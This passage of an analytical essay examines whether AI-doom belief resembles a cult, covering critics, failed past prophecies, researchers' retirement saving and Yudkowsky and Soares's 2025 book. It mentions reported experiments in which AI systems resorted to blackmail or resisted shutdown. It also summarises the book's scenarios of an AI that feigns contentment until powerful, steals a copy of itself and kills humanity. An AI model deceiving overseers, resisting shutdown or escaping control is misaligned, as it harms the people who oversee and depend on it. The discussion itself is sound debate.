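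In his annotations on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs noted that Andreessen treated Yudkowsky as typical, and called Yudkowsky "about as out-there as you can get". Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everybody, but he still thought that shouting "you're in a cult" did not answer whether it will.

### How well the religious comparison fits

To argue that the believers were millenarians, Andreessen copied a definition from Wikipedia and added AI equivalents in brackets. The coming transformation of society became the arrival of AI, after which the world would change into "AI utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world". The dramatic events became bans and airstrikes, and the purified world that follows the disaster became "AI bans". He reduced the reward of the faithful to people admitting they had been right.

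The last two entries are a poor fit. Millenarians look forward to the transformation, at least for themselves. Yudkowsky wants to prevent it, and if it comes he expects to die along with everyone else. If governments banned superintelligence, the world would be much like it is now.

Scholars of religion have found a closer match to apocalyptic religion among AI's enthusiasts. In 2008 Robert Geraci compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing with popular books on robotics and AI by authors such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. The ancient believers felt alienated from the world and expected God to end history, make a new world and raise the dead in glorified bodies. The modern authors expected evolution to take God's place, and people to upload their minds into machines and live in a virtual paradise. In 2019 the anthropologist Beth Singler, who did fieldwork among transhumanists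 (people who hope to transcend human limits through technology) and groups focused on superintelligence, described both hope and despair among them. The two moods are closely related, since many people who fear a badly made superintelligence also think a well-made one could end disease and perhaps death. Their view includes a saved world, which Yudkowsky's forecast lacks.

Other writers have applied the comparison to the industry itself. Bill Benzon's blog New Savanna (2026) places the utopian and catastrophic visions of AI in one American tradition dating back to the Puritan settlers, because both expect a decisive break in history. In Crooked Timber's *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), Henry Farrell wrote that technology's boosters use grand visions to dismiss the mess of the present and cast their opponents as enemies of progress.

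Andreessen's own essay also sounds religious in places. He promised every child an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", called the spread of AI a moral obligation to our children, and predicted that if AI ever replaced all human labour, the economy would climb towards a "material utopia". If promising paradise discredits a forecast, his is discredited too. This doesn't show that the people he attacked were right, since both sides could be reasoning badly. But it does suggest that the resemblance to religion is too common in talk about AI to show which forecasts are wrong.

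### Cegłowski and the people in robes

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a better version of the argument seven years earlier in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and published on his site, Idle Words. He asked his audience to imagine that visitors in funny robes come to the door and say a UFO will arrive in two years, and that after an hour their case seems unanswerable. If you take what he called the inside view, you judge their arguments and join them. If you take the outside view, you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult with a good argument.

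Cegłowski had a personal reason for trusting the outside view. As a young man he used to listen to a conspiracy radio show while driving home through the Vermont forest, and he would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was very easy to persuade. Scott Alexander had similarly written that he found each crackpot history he read convincing, then found its rebuttal just as convincing, and concluded that he couldn't trust his own judgement of such things.

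Cegłowski mainly asked how sincere belief in superintelligence changes people, and he thought it changed them for the worse. He said it tempts believers to grandiosity, because if trillions of future lives are at stake then no other problem matters. He had heard the same excuse under communism, where saving the world always took priority over fixing specific problems. He said believers are also tempted by "comic-book ethics", in which a few heroes save everybody by being clever. Some even start scheming like the machine they fear, and his favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. He called belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0", a faith for atheists who imagine building God instead of believing in him, and counted four ways in which it offered immortality.

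It is reasonable for someone who can't assess an argument to judge it by the people making it, but the group of people warning about AI risk changed after 2016. By the summer of 2023 it included two of the three scientists who had shared a Turing Award for deep learning, and the heads of several companies that were trying to build the technology they were warning about. Judging the argument this way might lead someone to suspect that the executives were selling something, as many people said again in September 2026, but it no longer leads directly to the conclusion that the group is a cult.

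Cegłowski's opening story also counts against relying on appearances. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos wondered if an atomic test could set fire to the atmosphere, which would have sounded as mad to an outsider as the UFO. They calculated that there was a safe margin, and the test went ahead. Cegłowski said they could be confident because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, but he thought our understanding of the mind was about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. If so, nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence. That is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's near-certainty and an equally good reason to doubt a confident dismissal, but it doesn't undermine most of the moderate estimates.

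He also argued about the substance, in a dozen or so short arguments. He said intelligence may not give much control over others, since Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked his cat into a carrier. Complex minds may also have complex motives, and not want to turn the universe into paper clips. The AI that worked in 2016 came from pouring data into simple neural networks, and he saw nothing in such a network that it could tweak to make itself smarter. One of his arguments supports the pessimists' case. He said we can't build a secure webcam, and so doubted we could write a flawless moral code for a machine when we only get one try. Yudkowsky agrees, and concludes that nobody should build the machine.

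Gray (2017), replying for MIRI in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, understood Cegłowski to be recommending scepticism about the premises and double scepticism about the extreme claims, attitudes and policies that seem to follow from them. That rule is sensible, and it counts more against Yudkowsky's proposals than against those of a researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent and wants more testing, because airstrikes on data centres need a much stronger case than safety research does.

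Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) brought the talk new readers in June 2026, presenting it as a critique of "AI doomerism". The post repeats Cegłowski's line that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment, but omits his 2016 qualifier, "given our current technology". By 2026 the technology had changed, and researchers were routinely running experiments to test AI systems for deception and for resistance to being switched off, though these experiments can't show what a superintelligence would do.

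### A century of predicted catastrophes

Ben Landau-Taylor made a historical case against AI doom in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. He found no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation. After the war, writers and statesmen across the West expected new weapons to do so. Since 1945 the public has feared global fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter, an uninhabitably hot planet and now AI. Landau-Taylor doesn't think this makes AI doom a form of millenarianism. He regards the old Christian movements as only a loose match, because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia.

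He describes a recurring pattern. Intellectuals point out, usually correctly, that some process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then write a vivid account of how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they state openly. Activists, journalists and film-makers repeat the story without the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years the public loses interest. He thinks the error is inferring that something will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

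Ben Recht, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, gave a class on forecasts of doom in November 2026 and wrote it up as *The Doom Franchise* (2026). He called the people around him in the Bay Area a "millenarian death cult" that differs from earlier ones mainly in its use of computers. Their forerunners, he wrote, were the population forecasters of the 1970s. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) supported similar fears with a computer simulation called World3. Then and now, forecasters extended an exponential curve and predicted disaster. Part of his objection is democratic, since charts and simulations make guesses look objective and leave people without the right expertise no say in the decision.

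Editorial writers make the same point by listing failed predictions. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (Issues & Insights, 2026) puts a warning by Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, above quotations from Ehrlich and the climate activist Greta Thunberg. The headline quotation has Coxon claiming that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade". Further down, the editorial quotes what he wrote, that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could". Coxon was reporting that other people believed this was possible, and the editors presented it as his own prediction.

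The best-known entries on such lists differ a good deal from one another:

| Who and when | Prediction | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley Baldwin, British politician, 1932 | The next war will wipe out European civilisation | The Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europeans |
| Paul Ehrlich, 1970 | Between 100 and 200 million people a year will starve over the next ten years | Famines killed several million in the whole decade |
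| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | If growth continues unchanged, it will hit the planet's limits within a hundred years | Metals, fuel and food are more plentiful than in 1972, but the deadline is 2072 |
| Jimmy Carter, 1977 | The world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s | Companies found more oil, and proven reserves in the US are 28 per cent higher |
| Greta Thunberg, 2018 | Climate change will wipe out humanity unless people stop using fossil fuels within five years | People went on using them; the prediction has no date for the extinction |

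Ehrlich was wrong by a huge margin. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation, though right to fear the bombing of cities. Carter was describing what would happen if demand kept growing at its old rate, and Thunberg was passing on what she took to be a scientist's warning. Only Thunberg's warning is about human extinction, and it can't have failed yet.

### What the failures prove

People compile these lists from predictions that failed. Andreessen recommended the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old panics about new technology, and Jacobs asked in the margin where it listed the people who had correctly predicted bad outcomes. Some predictions of harm have been accurate. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found in 2019 that ten of 17 global warming projections published since 1970 matched the warming that followed. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed the 2023 statement on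 AI, said he took its warning seriously because the world had failed to heed the early warnings about climate change. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* quotes his remark as evidence that he takes up one apocalyptic cause after another.

Some disasters also failed to happen because people believed the warnings. Rivers in rich countries are clean again because governments made factories treat their waste in the 1970s, as Landau-Taylor describes, and the ozone layer is recovering because manufacturers stopped using the chemicals that damaged it. He rightly takes this as evidence that industrial societies can solve such problems. But they solved them partly because enough people were alarmed, so a list of failed prophecies doesn't show which warnings were wrong and which helped prevent a disaster.

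Nobody could look back on a prophecy of extinction that came true, which also makes such prophecies hard to judge by their record. Suppose that a certain kind of prophet is right three times in ten. If ten of these prophets predict famines or oil shortages, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so ten failures would be strong evidence that such prophets are right less than three times in ten. If the ten had predicted human extinction instead, anyone alive to count would find ten failures, whether the prophets' true rate was three in ten or zero.

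Survival still has some value as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, humanity's survival counts somewhat against past prophets who thought extinction was very likely, though philosophers disagree about how much. In any case, it would be evidence against the dangers those prophets feared, such as fallout, and would be little evidence about a technology that nobody has built yet.

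The point about hindsight also doesn't help anyone who predicted an event people would survive and gave a date, because survivors can check the prediction, as they have checked Ehrlich's. Around the turn of the century, the young Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He has since disowned much of his early writing, but it is fair to remember the forecast when judging his confidence about another technology. He now avoids giving dates for superintelligence, as Landau-Taylor notes, which is honest if he doesn't know but leaves outsiders with less to check.

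Other people worried about AI do give dates. Kokotajlo and several co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They named it after the year they then thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive, though their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. If those years pass and AI is still far from human level, they will simply have made a wrong forecast.

In reply to the claim that such forecasts have done well so far, Recht argues that the forecasters got them from talking to engineers and listening to executives' speeches. He calls them "design documents, not forecasts", and says companies with trillions of dollars are now carrying them out. If he is right, the forecasters deserve less credit for foresight. But the comparison with the 1970s would also fail, because no company was spending trillions to bring about a famine. Someone would also be more likely to build superintelligence,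 and disaster would be no less likely if they did. Recht ends by saying that the technologists' desires are what should scare us, which makes him an unlikely ally for Andreessen.

### Belief inside and outside the community

A closed community, a revered founder and a promised paradise are all reasons to give less weight to what a group's members believe. People in a closed community hear more arguments for the shared view than against it. Deference leaves fewer independent opinions, so if fifty people put the chance of doom at 90 per cent because they trust Yudkowsky, an outsider has learned only his opinion. The hope of paradise, or of being one of the few who saved the world, gives people a motive to believe. But none of this affects an argument that readers can check for themselves, and if the step from imperfect control of AI to everyone's death is weak, it is equally weak whoever makes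 the argument.

These suspicions apply much better to people close to Yudkowsky than to the typical researcher. Even at MIRI, the five estimates in the 2021 poll ranged from 66 to 98 per cent, too widely to be explained by simple obedience, though none of them was low. Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have no connection with his circle, and even those who had barely thought about the subject gave a median of 5 per cent, which a doomsday cult can't explain.

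Some of these critics also object to people who give moderate estimates. Cegłowski objected to "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities", which is the reasoning of people who think doom unlikely but worry about it for the sake of trillions of future lives. Someone near-certain of dying soon has reason to worry without counting those lives. Landau-Taylor criticises cautious experts because people who speak only of possible scenarios are never publicly wrong, and because they lend their authority to popularisers who drop the caveats. He also names Katja Grace as a prominent "AI Doomer" and says that her surveys provide no information about when superhuman AI will arrive, citing work by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock on when it is useful to combine forecasts. That objection would presumably apply even if every respondent had put the probability of doom at 3 per cent.

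Some of the people he has in mind accept part of the criticism. Grace wrote in 2022 that she suspected a bias in thinking about AI risk toward treating any force greater than zero as arbitrarily strong. If there is some pressure for AI systems to pursue goals of their own, people assume it will quickly make them pursue those goals relentlessly. If a regulation wouldn't stop every dangerous project, they call it worthless. She called this a bad mental habit but allowed that her diagnosis might be unfair.

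Early in 2023 a sceptic inside the movement wrote that people who move to the Bay Area often raise their estimates of the risk, and he took this as a sign of social pressure. Soares had argued that the common method of multiplying the probabilities of several steps gives estimates that are too low. The sceptic felt that he was expected to accept this argument rather than treat it as one among others. A defender of high estimates found Soares's argument convincing but agreed that nobody should call the matter settled. He thought that there was stronger social pressure against high estimates in the rest of society, where the idea sounds like science fiction.

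In the same discussion, a commenter who put the risk at about 5 per cent said the figure already allowed for such habits, because the commenter deferred only "at a discount" to people who knew a great deal about AI and gave high estimates. The commenter added that if moderates routinely discount the views of the most worried people, those people have a reason to name even higher numbers, to bring the moderates closer to the estimate they believe is right. Another participant saw the incentive but no sign that anybody was acting on it, and suspected that people choose 5 per cent simply because they can't rule doom out.

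## Researchers who stopped saving for retirement

Andreessen accused people worried about AI of behaving like a cult, but he gave few examples of their behaviour. In August 2025 The Atlantic reported that a well-known researcher had stopped paying into his pension because he expected AI to end the world first, a detail that was easy to picture. Journalists in several countries repeated the story, and it became exaggerated as it spread.

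### Two remarks in The Atlantic

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) opens by reporting that Nate Soares puts no money into his 401(k), an American retirement account to which employers often contribute. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said.

Wong wrote that he had heard "a similar rationale" a few weeks earlier from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, but the words he quoted from Hendrycks are much weaker. Hendrycks expected a world in which "everything is fully automated" by the time he could draw on a retirement fund, with the caveat "if we're around". His main point was that savings may matter little once machines do all the work, and he mentioned extinction only as a possibility.

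Two years earlier, Hendrycks had given another reason. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reported that he wasn't paying into his 401(k) because he saw a substantial chance of catastrophe in the longer run and wanted money he could get at. Americans who withdraw from these accounts before about age sixty usually pay a penalty. His reason makes sense only for someone who expects to survive the catastrophe and need cash afterwards.

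*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* called the scenario *AI 2027* "fan-fictional" in places, but Wong did not want to ridicule either man. He thought chatbots' real failures had made the underlying worries harder to dismiss. He also noted that the insults had spread. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had recently used "doomer cult" for people who called for AI regulation and feared mass job losses, which is not the catastrophe Soares has in mind.

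### From two men to "AI experts"

The technology site Futurism put the label "AI Death Cult" above its version of the story, Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*. The rest of the headline gave the reason, that they assume AI will kill us all by then. The "experts" were two people, Soares and Hendrycks. Tangermann also wrote that Hendrycks expected humanity to be gone by his retirement, omitting the "if" in Hendrycks's statement and his mention of an automated economy. The article was more sympathetic than its label. It listed experiments in which AI systems had resorted to blackmail or resisted being switched off, and it cited companies' financial motive to give AI more control as one reason to take the prophecies seriously.

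The Serbian news site Kurir went further in *Šokantno priznanje poznatog istraživača veštačke inteligencije* ("Shocking admission by a well-known artificial intelligence researcher"). It said that a growing number of AI experts reject saving for a pension, although Wong had reported no such trend. It repeated the altered version of Hendrycks's remark, and its headline turned Soares's "I just don't expect" into "The world will not exist!" Yet Kurir sided with the researchers and assured readers that their fears came from concrete analysis. Journalists who admired the researchers had the same motive to exaggerate as those who scorned them, because many experts make a better story than two.

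None of these three articles included either man's estimate of the probability of AI doom, though both have given estimates far above the typical researcher's. Someone who read only that "AI experts" had given up on their pensions would probably have thought the typical expert was close to despair.

The story resurfaced on 21 October 2026 with the release of a podcast in which Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, interviewed Soares. Soares said that he still had a 401(k) from his time at Google but hadn't contributed for a decade. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he now gave better than even odds of human extinction in less than ten years and added, "I don't think it's inevitable."

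Several headline writers chose wording that implied certainty. At Fortune, Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026) quoted the phrase "AI kills all humans guy" and gave the odds in the summary. Futurism's second article, Wilkins's *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026), described him as "So Sure We're All Going to Die". Moneywise ran Esposito's *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (2026) above a summary that put the odds at over 50 per cent. The Slovenian tabloid Slovenske novice, in *Strokovnjak za umetno inteligenco prenehal varčevati*, put a sentence in quotation marks in its headline, "There's no point, AI will kill us all in the next 10 years", but the article gave the odds as over 50 per cent and said Soares was working to prevent the outcome.

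The headlines suggested far more certainty than the better than even chance reported beneath them. But they were closer to Soares's whole view, because he is nearly certain of what would happen if anyone built a superintelligence.

In this second round the ridicule was mostly about Soares himself, and financial writers treated his decision as a mistake about money. *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (Tiarsmith, 2026) invited readers to try living on the average retiree's state pension of $2,095 a month, and noted that people who stop contributing also lose their employer's share. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *Expert na umělou inteligenci přestal spořit na důchod*, was more careful than most. It called the decision a personal consequence of Soares's own belief, set it beside the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and warned that the survey's questions did not cover the next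 ten years. Mint similarly compared his odds with estimates of around 10 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger.

The ten years without contributions are also less dramatic than they sound. Soares left Google roughly a decade ago, and Americans can't keep contributing to a former employer's plan, though he could have saved elsewhere.

### How much a worried person should save

Suppose that a woman divides her income between spending now and saving for old age. She cares equally about both periods and her savings earn no interest. Let q be the probability that the savings will be usable, meaning that she is alive to spend them and money still buys things. Measure her satisfaction by the logarithm of what she spends, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If she saves a share s of her income, her expected satisfaction is

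ln(1 − s) + q ln(s).

Saving slightly more costs her 1/(1 − s) now and brings an expected q/s later. At the best share these are equal, which gives

s = q/(1 + q).

A researcher who is sure that she will be able to use her savings should save 50 per cent. If she thinks the probability is 0.9, she should save 47 per cent. At 0.5 she should save 33 per cent, and at 0.05 she should save 5 per cent. A 10 per cent risk of extinction therefore barely changes how much she should save, while near-certainty of extinction reduces it to almost nothing.

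Few people save half their income, because most expect to earn a salary for much longer than they draw a pension. Giving old age less weight to reflect this produces a similar pattern. Someone who would normally save 10 per cent of her income should save 9 per cent at q = 0.9, about 5 per cent at q = 0.5 and 0.5 per cent at q = 0.05.

So the joke about pensions works against someone who is near-certain of doom and keeps saving as before, but not against someone who puts the risk at one in ten. A column in The Irish Times aimed it at people with the lower estimate in September 2026, asking why anyone should invest in a pension when there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans before the next men's football World Cup, in 2030. By the formula, a reader who accepted that forecast should move about three euros in every hundred from the pension to the piggy bank. The columnist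 seems to have partly recognised this, because the piece ends by cheerfully noting that humanity has an almost 90 per cent chance of reaching 2030.

The column had also conflated Hubinger's figure for the next ten years with the end-of-the-decade date in Jacob Coxon's post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes.

### Six researchers and their savings

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety specialists about their estimates of AI risk and their money, and newspapers elsewhere reported the answers. The table lists the answers given in Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*, along with what the formula would recommend if each estimate were the whole risk before retirement.

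| Researcher | Estimate of catastrophe or extinction | Saving for retirement | Best share by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% within a century, unless humanity changes course | Continues | 0.1% |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% in his lifetime | Continues | 23% |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% within ten years | Stopped | Under 33% |
| David Krueger | Over 50%, possibly within five years | Does no planning | Under 33% |
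| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | Saves more than before | 46% |
| Andreas Kirsch | No figure; considers extinction possible | Unchanged | – |

The formula describes these six people poorly. Yampolskiy, the most pessimistic, pays in the maximum. He told Business Insider that even a 0.1 per cent chance of survival is worth preparing for, because he would rather not be poor if he survives. By the formula, that chance justifies saving only a thousandth of his income. The length of his forecast is a better defence of his saving. If the risk were the same every year, somebody with a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction over a century would still have a 25 per cent chance of reaching a retirement twenty years away, and should save 20 per cent. He is also comfortably off, according to *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), an account of the report in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα, so saving costs him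 little.

Soares's odds for the next ten years don't explain his choice either, because at q = 0.5 he should still save a third of his income. His older estimate of more than 95 per cent would explain it if he also expected companies to build superintelligence before he grows old.

Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, is the only one of the six with a moderate estimate. He thinks advanced AI may eliminate jobs, a risk the formula leaves out, so he saves more in case he can't earn. He owns shares in the AI data-centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius and the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix, and keeps about half of his portfolio in global index funds. If AI turns out to be unimportant, he thinks he will lose money on the shares but have many working years to earn it back. He would profit from them in the futures where he needs the money, though critics could call it hypocritical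 to invest in an industry that worries him.

Four of the six are still saving for retirement. The Swedish business site Dagens PS nonetheless headlined its article, *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, with the AI expert who doesn't save and thinks we will be extinct in ten years. The article itself reported Yampolskiy's and Gleave's reasons for saving quite fairly.

### Musk's advice not to save

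Savings could also become useless if AI creates abundance. In January 2026 Elon Musk said on a podcast that nobody should worry about "squirreling money away" for retirement in ten or twenty years, because it wouldn't matter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that Musk expected AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and AI and robots to raise output so much that everyone could have whatever they wanted. In the formula, abundance lowers q, as extinction does.

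Critics mocked him too, but for greed. Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* noted that he had just gone to court over a $139 billion pay package, had called Social Security, the American state pension, a Ponzi scheme, and in 2023 had wanted to pause AI development because of the danger to humanity. It concluded that his predictions mainly indicate that he needs more money. Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton business school, objected more soberly that even if AI creates great wealth, there is no guarantee that everyone will get a share, Dagens PS reported.

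Gizmodo also argued that saving is the safer bet. If Musk is right, people who saved will still have everything they need, including the luxuries they went without. If he is wrong, those who followed his advice will be poor. The argument is less effective against Soares, because in the future he expects, a saver would never get to take the holiday she postponed. But Musk was advising a large audience, many of whom have little saved, whereas Soares was describing his own retirement account. The reports of his two interviews don't show him advising anyone else to stop saving.

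### University, children and protest

Some people have also changed their plans for education and family spending. Marketplace's 2023 report described Joshua Clymer, a Columbia student who had taken a year off to work at the Center for AI Safety and didn't expect to go back. A colleague in his office had left Stanford. Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, had not opened a college fund for their children, aged eight and six, and were planning an expensive extra holiday instead. "Most people look at us like we're crazy," she said. Marketplace called such people "true believers", but their main belief was that AI would take over most work. Clymer left university mainly because he wanted to work on AI safety while the job still existed. All of them admitted that they might be wrong, and none of their choices required near-certainty of extinction.

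The Spectator's columnist wrote in *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* that people with a high p(doom) "seem otherwise intelligent" but see no point in having children or planning far ahead. The columnist first explained how a p(doom) of 0.1 differs from one of 0.9, using the example of Yudkowsky, who had told young people not to expect a long life. This is fair to people with moderate estimates. Krueger, who has chosen not to have children, puts extinction at over 50 per cent. A risk of one in ten would be a weak reason for that choice. In England around 1900, more than one baby in ten died before its first birthday, yet large families were common.

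Protesters have attracted less mockery of this kind, perhaps because their choices are harder to laugh at. In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, carries posters that read "AI will kill us all", without qualification. Police have arrested members who chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that some had lived in homeless shelters after moving to Oakland to work for the cause. Infighting has since split the group, and Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, went missing in late 2025.

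Alex Wennerberg, a San Francisco blogger, wrote that the activists "seem to have been driven a little bit mad". He meant it partly as praise, because they clearly believed what they said. He found them easier to understand than the calm researchers who make charts about the end of the world.

### The charge that calm people can't mean it

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a long post on X that there was maybe a 20 per cent chance that within a year AI systems with the wrong goals would stop people from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Joe Bernstein of the New York Times asked what kind of mind could believe this and respond with a lengthy, carefully worded post. Wennerberg took up the question, writing that if he believed in a 10 to 50 per cent chance of human extinction next year, he would be out of his mind with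 fear, as most people would.

He didn't accuse the researchers of lying, but he thought they had trained themselves to stay calm and study the problem, and had suppressed the fear that would make outsiders believe them. He also suspected that they secretly enjoyed the drama. Others doubt their sincerity more directly. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some forecasters the odds might be partly a marketing strategy. *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, an essay by a colleague of Wong's, suggested that anyone who truly expects superintelligence soon would probably build a bunker, quit their job or join the cause.

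Wennerberg's comparison overstates what the researchers claimed. Shlegeris's 20 per cent included wars and other disasters that most people would survive. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was for extinction within ten years, or about 1 per cent a year if the risk is steady. An American man has roughly that chance of dying in the year he turns sixty, and most men that age go to work as usual. Everyone dying is far worse than one man dying, so a person might reasonably grieve more over it. But people don't seem able to stay terrified for years of a danger they can't see, even if they sincerely believe in it.

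Another way to test sincerity is to ask for a bet, but anyone who wins a bet on extinction will be dead. Betting against the shares of AI companies is no better, because the shares would probably keep rising until shortly before the disaster, and the winnings would be worthless after it. The economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying Yudkowsky in advance. Caplan gave him $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of extinction by then is above 50 per cent. The bet is good evidence that he means what he says, but it is in effect a loan on poor terms. Somebody with a p(doom) of 10 per cent should refuse it, and refusing would not show whether they were sincere.

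People with moderate estimates could probably answer accusations of both cultishness and insincerity by saving about as much as anyone else, working on the problem if they have the skills, and explaining that a one-in-ten risk hardly changes how much they should save for retirement. This won't persuade people who expect visible fear.

People who are nearly certain of doom have a harder time avoiding ridicule. Soares stopped saving, and Futurism covered him under the label "AI Death Cult". Yampolskiy keeps saving, and a sceptic can ask whether he believes his own estimate. Krueger has perhaps the best answer to both criticisms. He says he gave up enormous financial incentives to work on preventing the disaster, and the newspapers that retold the Business Insider report repeated this without mocking him. Turning down a large salary is hard to fake because it is expensive, and people often do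 it for more ordinary causes. It also makes sense given his belief that extinction is likely but preventable.

Researchers' choice of employer can also draw criticism. Wennerberg thought it very peculiar that Hubinger would respond to a possible apocalypse by leading safety work at a company building the technology. Those at non-profits face a different suspicion, which Andreessen voiced in 2023, that someone is paying them to be afraid.

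## The 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, a few weeks after The Atlantic reported that Soares had stopped saving for retirement. The book gives their full reasons for expecting the end of the world. They wrote it for people who had never heard of LessWrong and answered further objections on a website. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Resources for Introduction*, the book on its own covers "the entire core argument", so critics could fairly treat it as their considered case.

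### From training to extinction

The book is about superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as AI that is smarter than humanity collectively. They don't think any current system could kill everyone, and they don't say when one will. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), they expect superintelligence anyway because companies plan to build it and would profit from it, AI that does AI research could speed up the work, and no law of physics keeps machines less intelligent than people.

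The book's argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers arrange billions of numbers into a language model and let an algorithm adjust them for months, using trillions of words of text. Nobody can read the finished numbers and work out how the model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers grow an AI rather than craft it. They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

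Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that an AI trained to succeed will have goals, in the sense that a chess program wants to win when it defends its pieces and lays traps. These goals needn't be the ones its makers intended. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people ended up liking ice cream and using contraception.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten describes the book's main illustration, in which a company trains an imaginary chatbot called Mink to keep its users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat all day. If training happens to leave it with a slight preference for artificial chat partners, it kills the humans. With further quirks, it prefers strings of nonsense, or prefers angry partners to happy ones. The book predicts that real training will produce many such quirks, which nobody could list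 in advance. Until it was powerful enough to act on its preferences, Mink would claim to enjoy good conversations with people, because its makers reward that.

Yudkowsky and Soares think hardly any of the goals that could arise this way would be best served by keeping people alive. They expect humanity to lose a conflict with a superintelligence as badly as the cavalry of 1825 would lose to a modern army, because it could think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself in minutes. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself and releases a virus that gives people cancer. People desperate for cures then give it more and more computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that this story "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways.

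The last part of the argument is that safety research isn't ready. Engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on an AI that could. The authors compare this with launching a space probe, which nobody can repair once it has left. They want a treaty to stop work on more powerful AI. Clara Collier's review for Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible*, reports that the treaty would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. As in Yudkowsky's TIME article, governments would bomb rogue data centres if nothing else worked.

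The title leaves out the condition that Yudkowsky had attached to his claim in TIME. The full claim is that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Zvi Mowshowitz stated this condition in *Book Review*, and said he would add "probably" before "dies". If researchers learned to choose an AI's goals reliably, the argument would no longer give a reason to expect extinction, and Yudkowsky would welcome superintelligence. He told Sigal Samuel of Vox, who wrote *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (2025), that humanity will eventually need superintelligence to settle other solar systems before the sun dies.

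Soares told Samuel that he objects even to the word "risk". He said that people in a car speeding towards a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk" but shout at the driver to stop. He seems to mean that "risk" suggests the fall might not happen even if the car goes over the edge. He does consider it uncertain whether the car will stop, so he can be nearly sure of the outcome if it doesn't and still say that the outcome isn't inevitable. But the comparison assumes what he needs to prove, that the results of building a superintelligence are as predictable as a fall, when nobody has seen what a superintelligence does.

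### The premise that carries the certainty

Many researchers with much lower estimates of the risk accept a good part of this argument. Hardly anyone disputes that companies train AI instead of writing it line by line. Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, says AI safety advocates still widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world. She says they disagree more about whether everyone would die.

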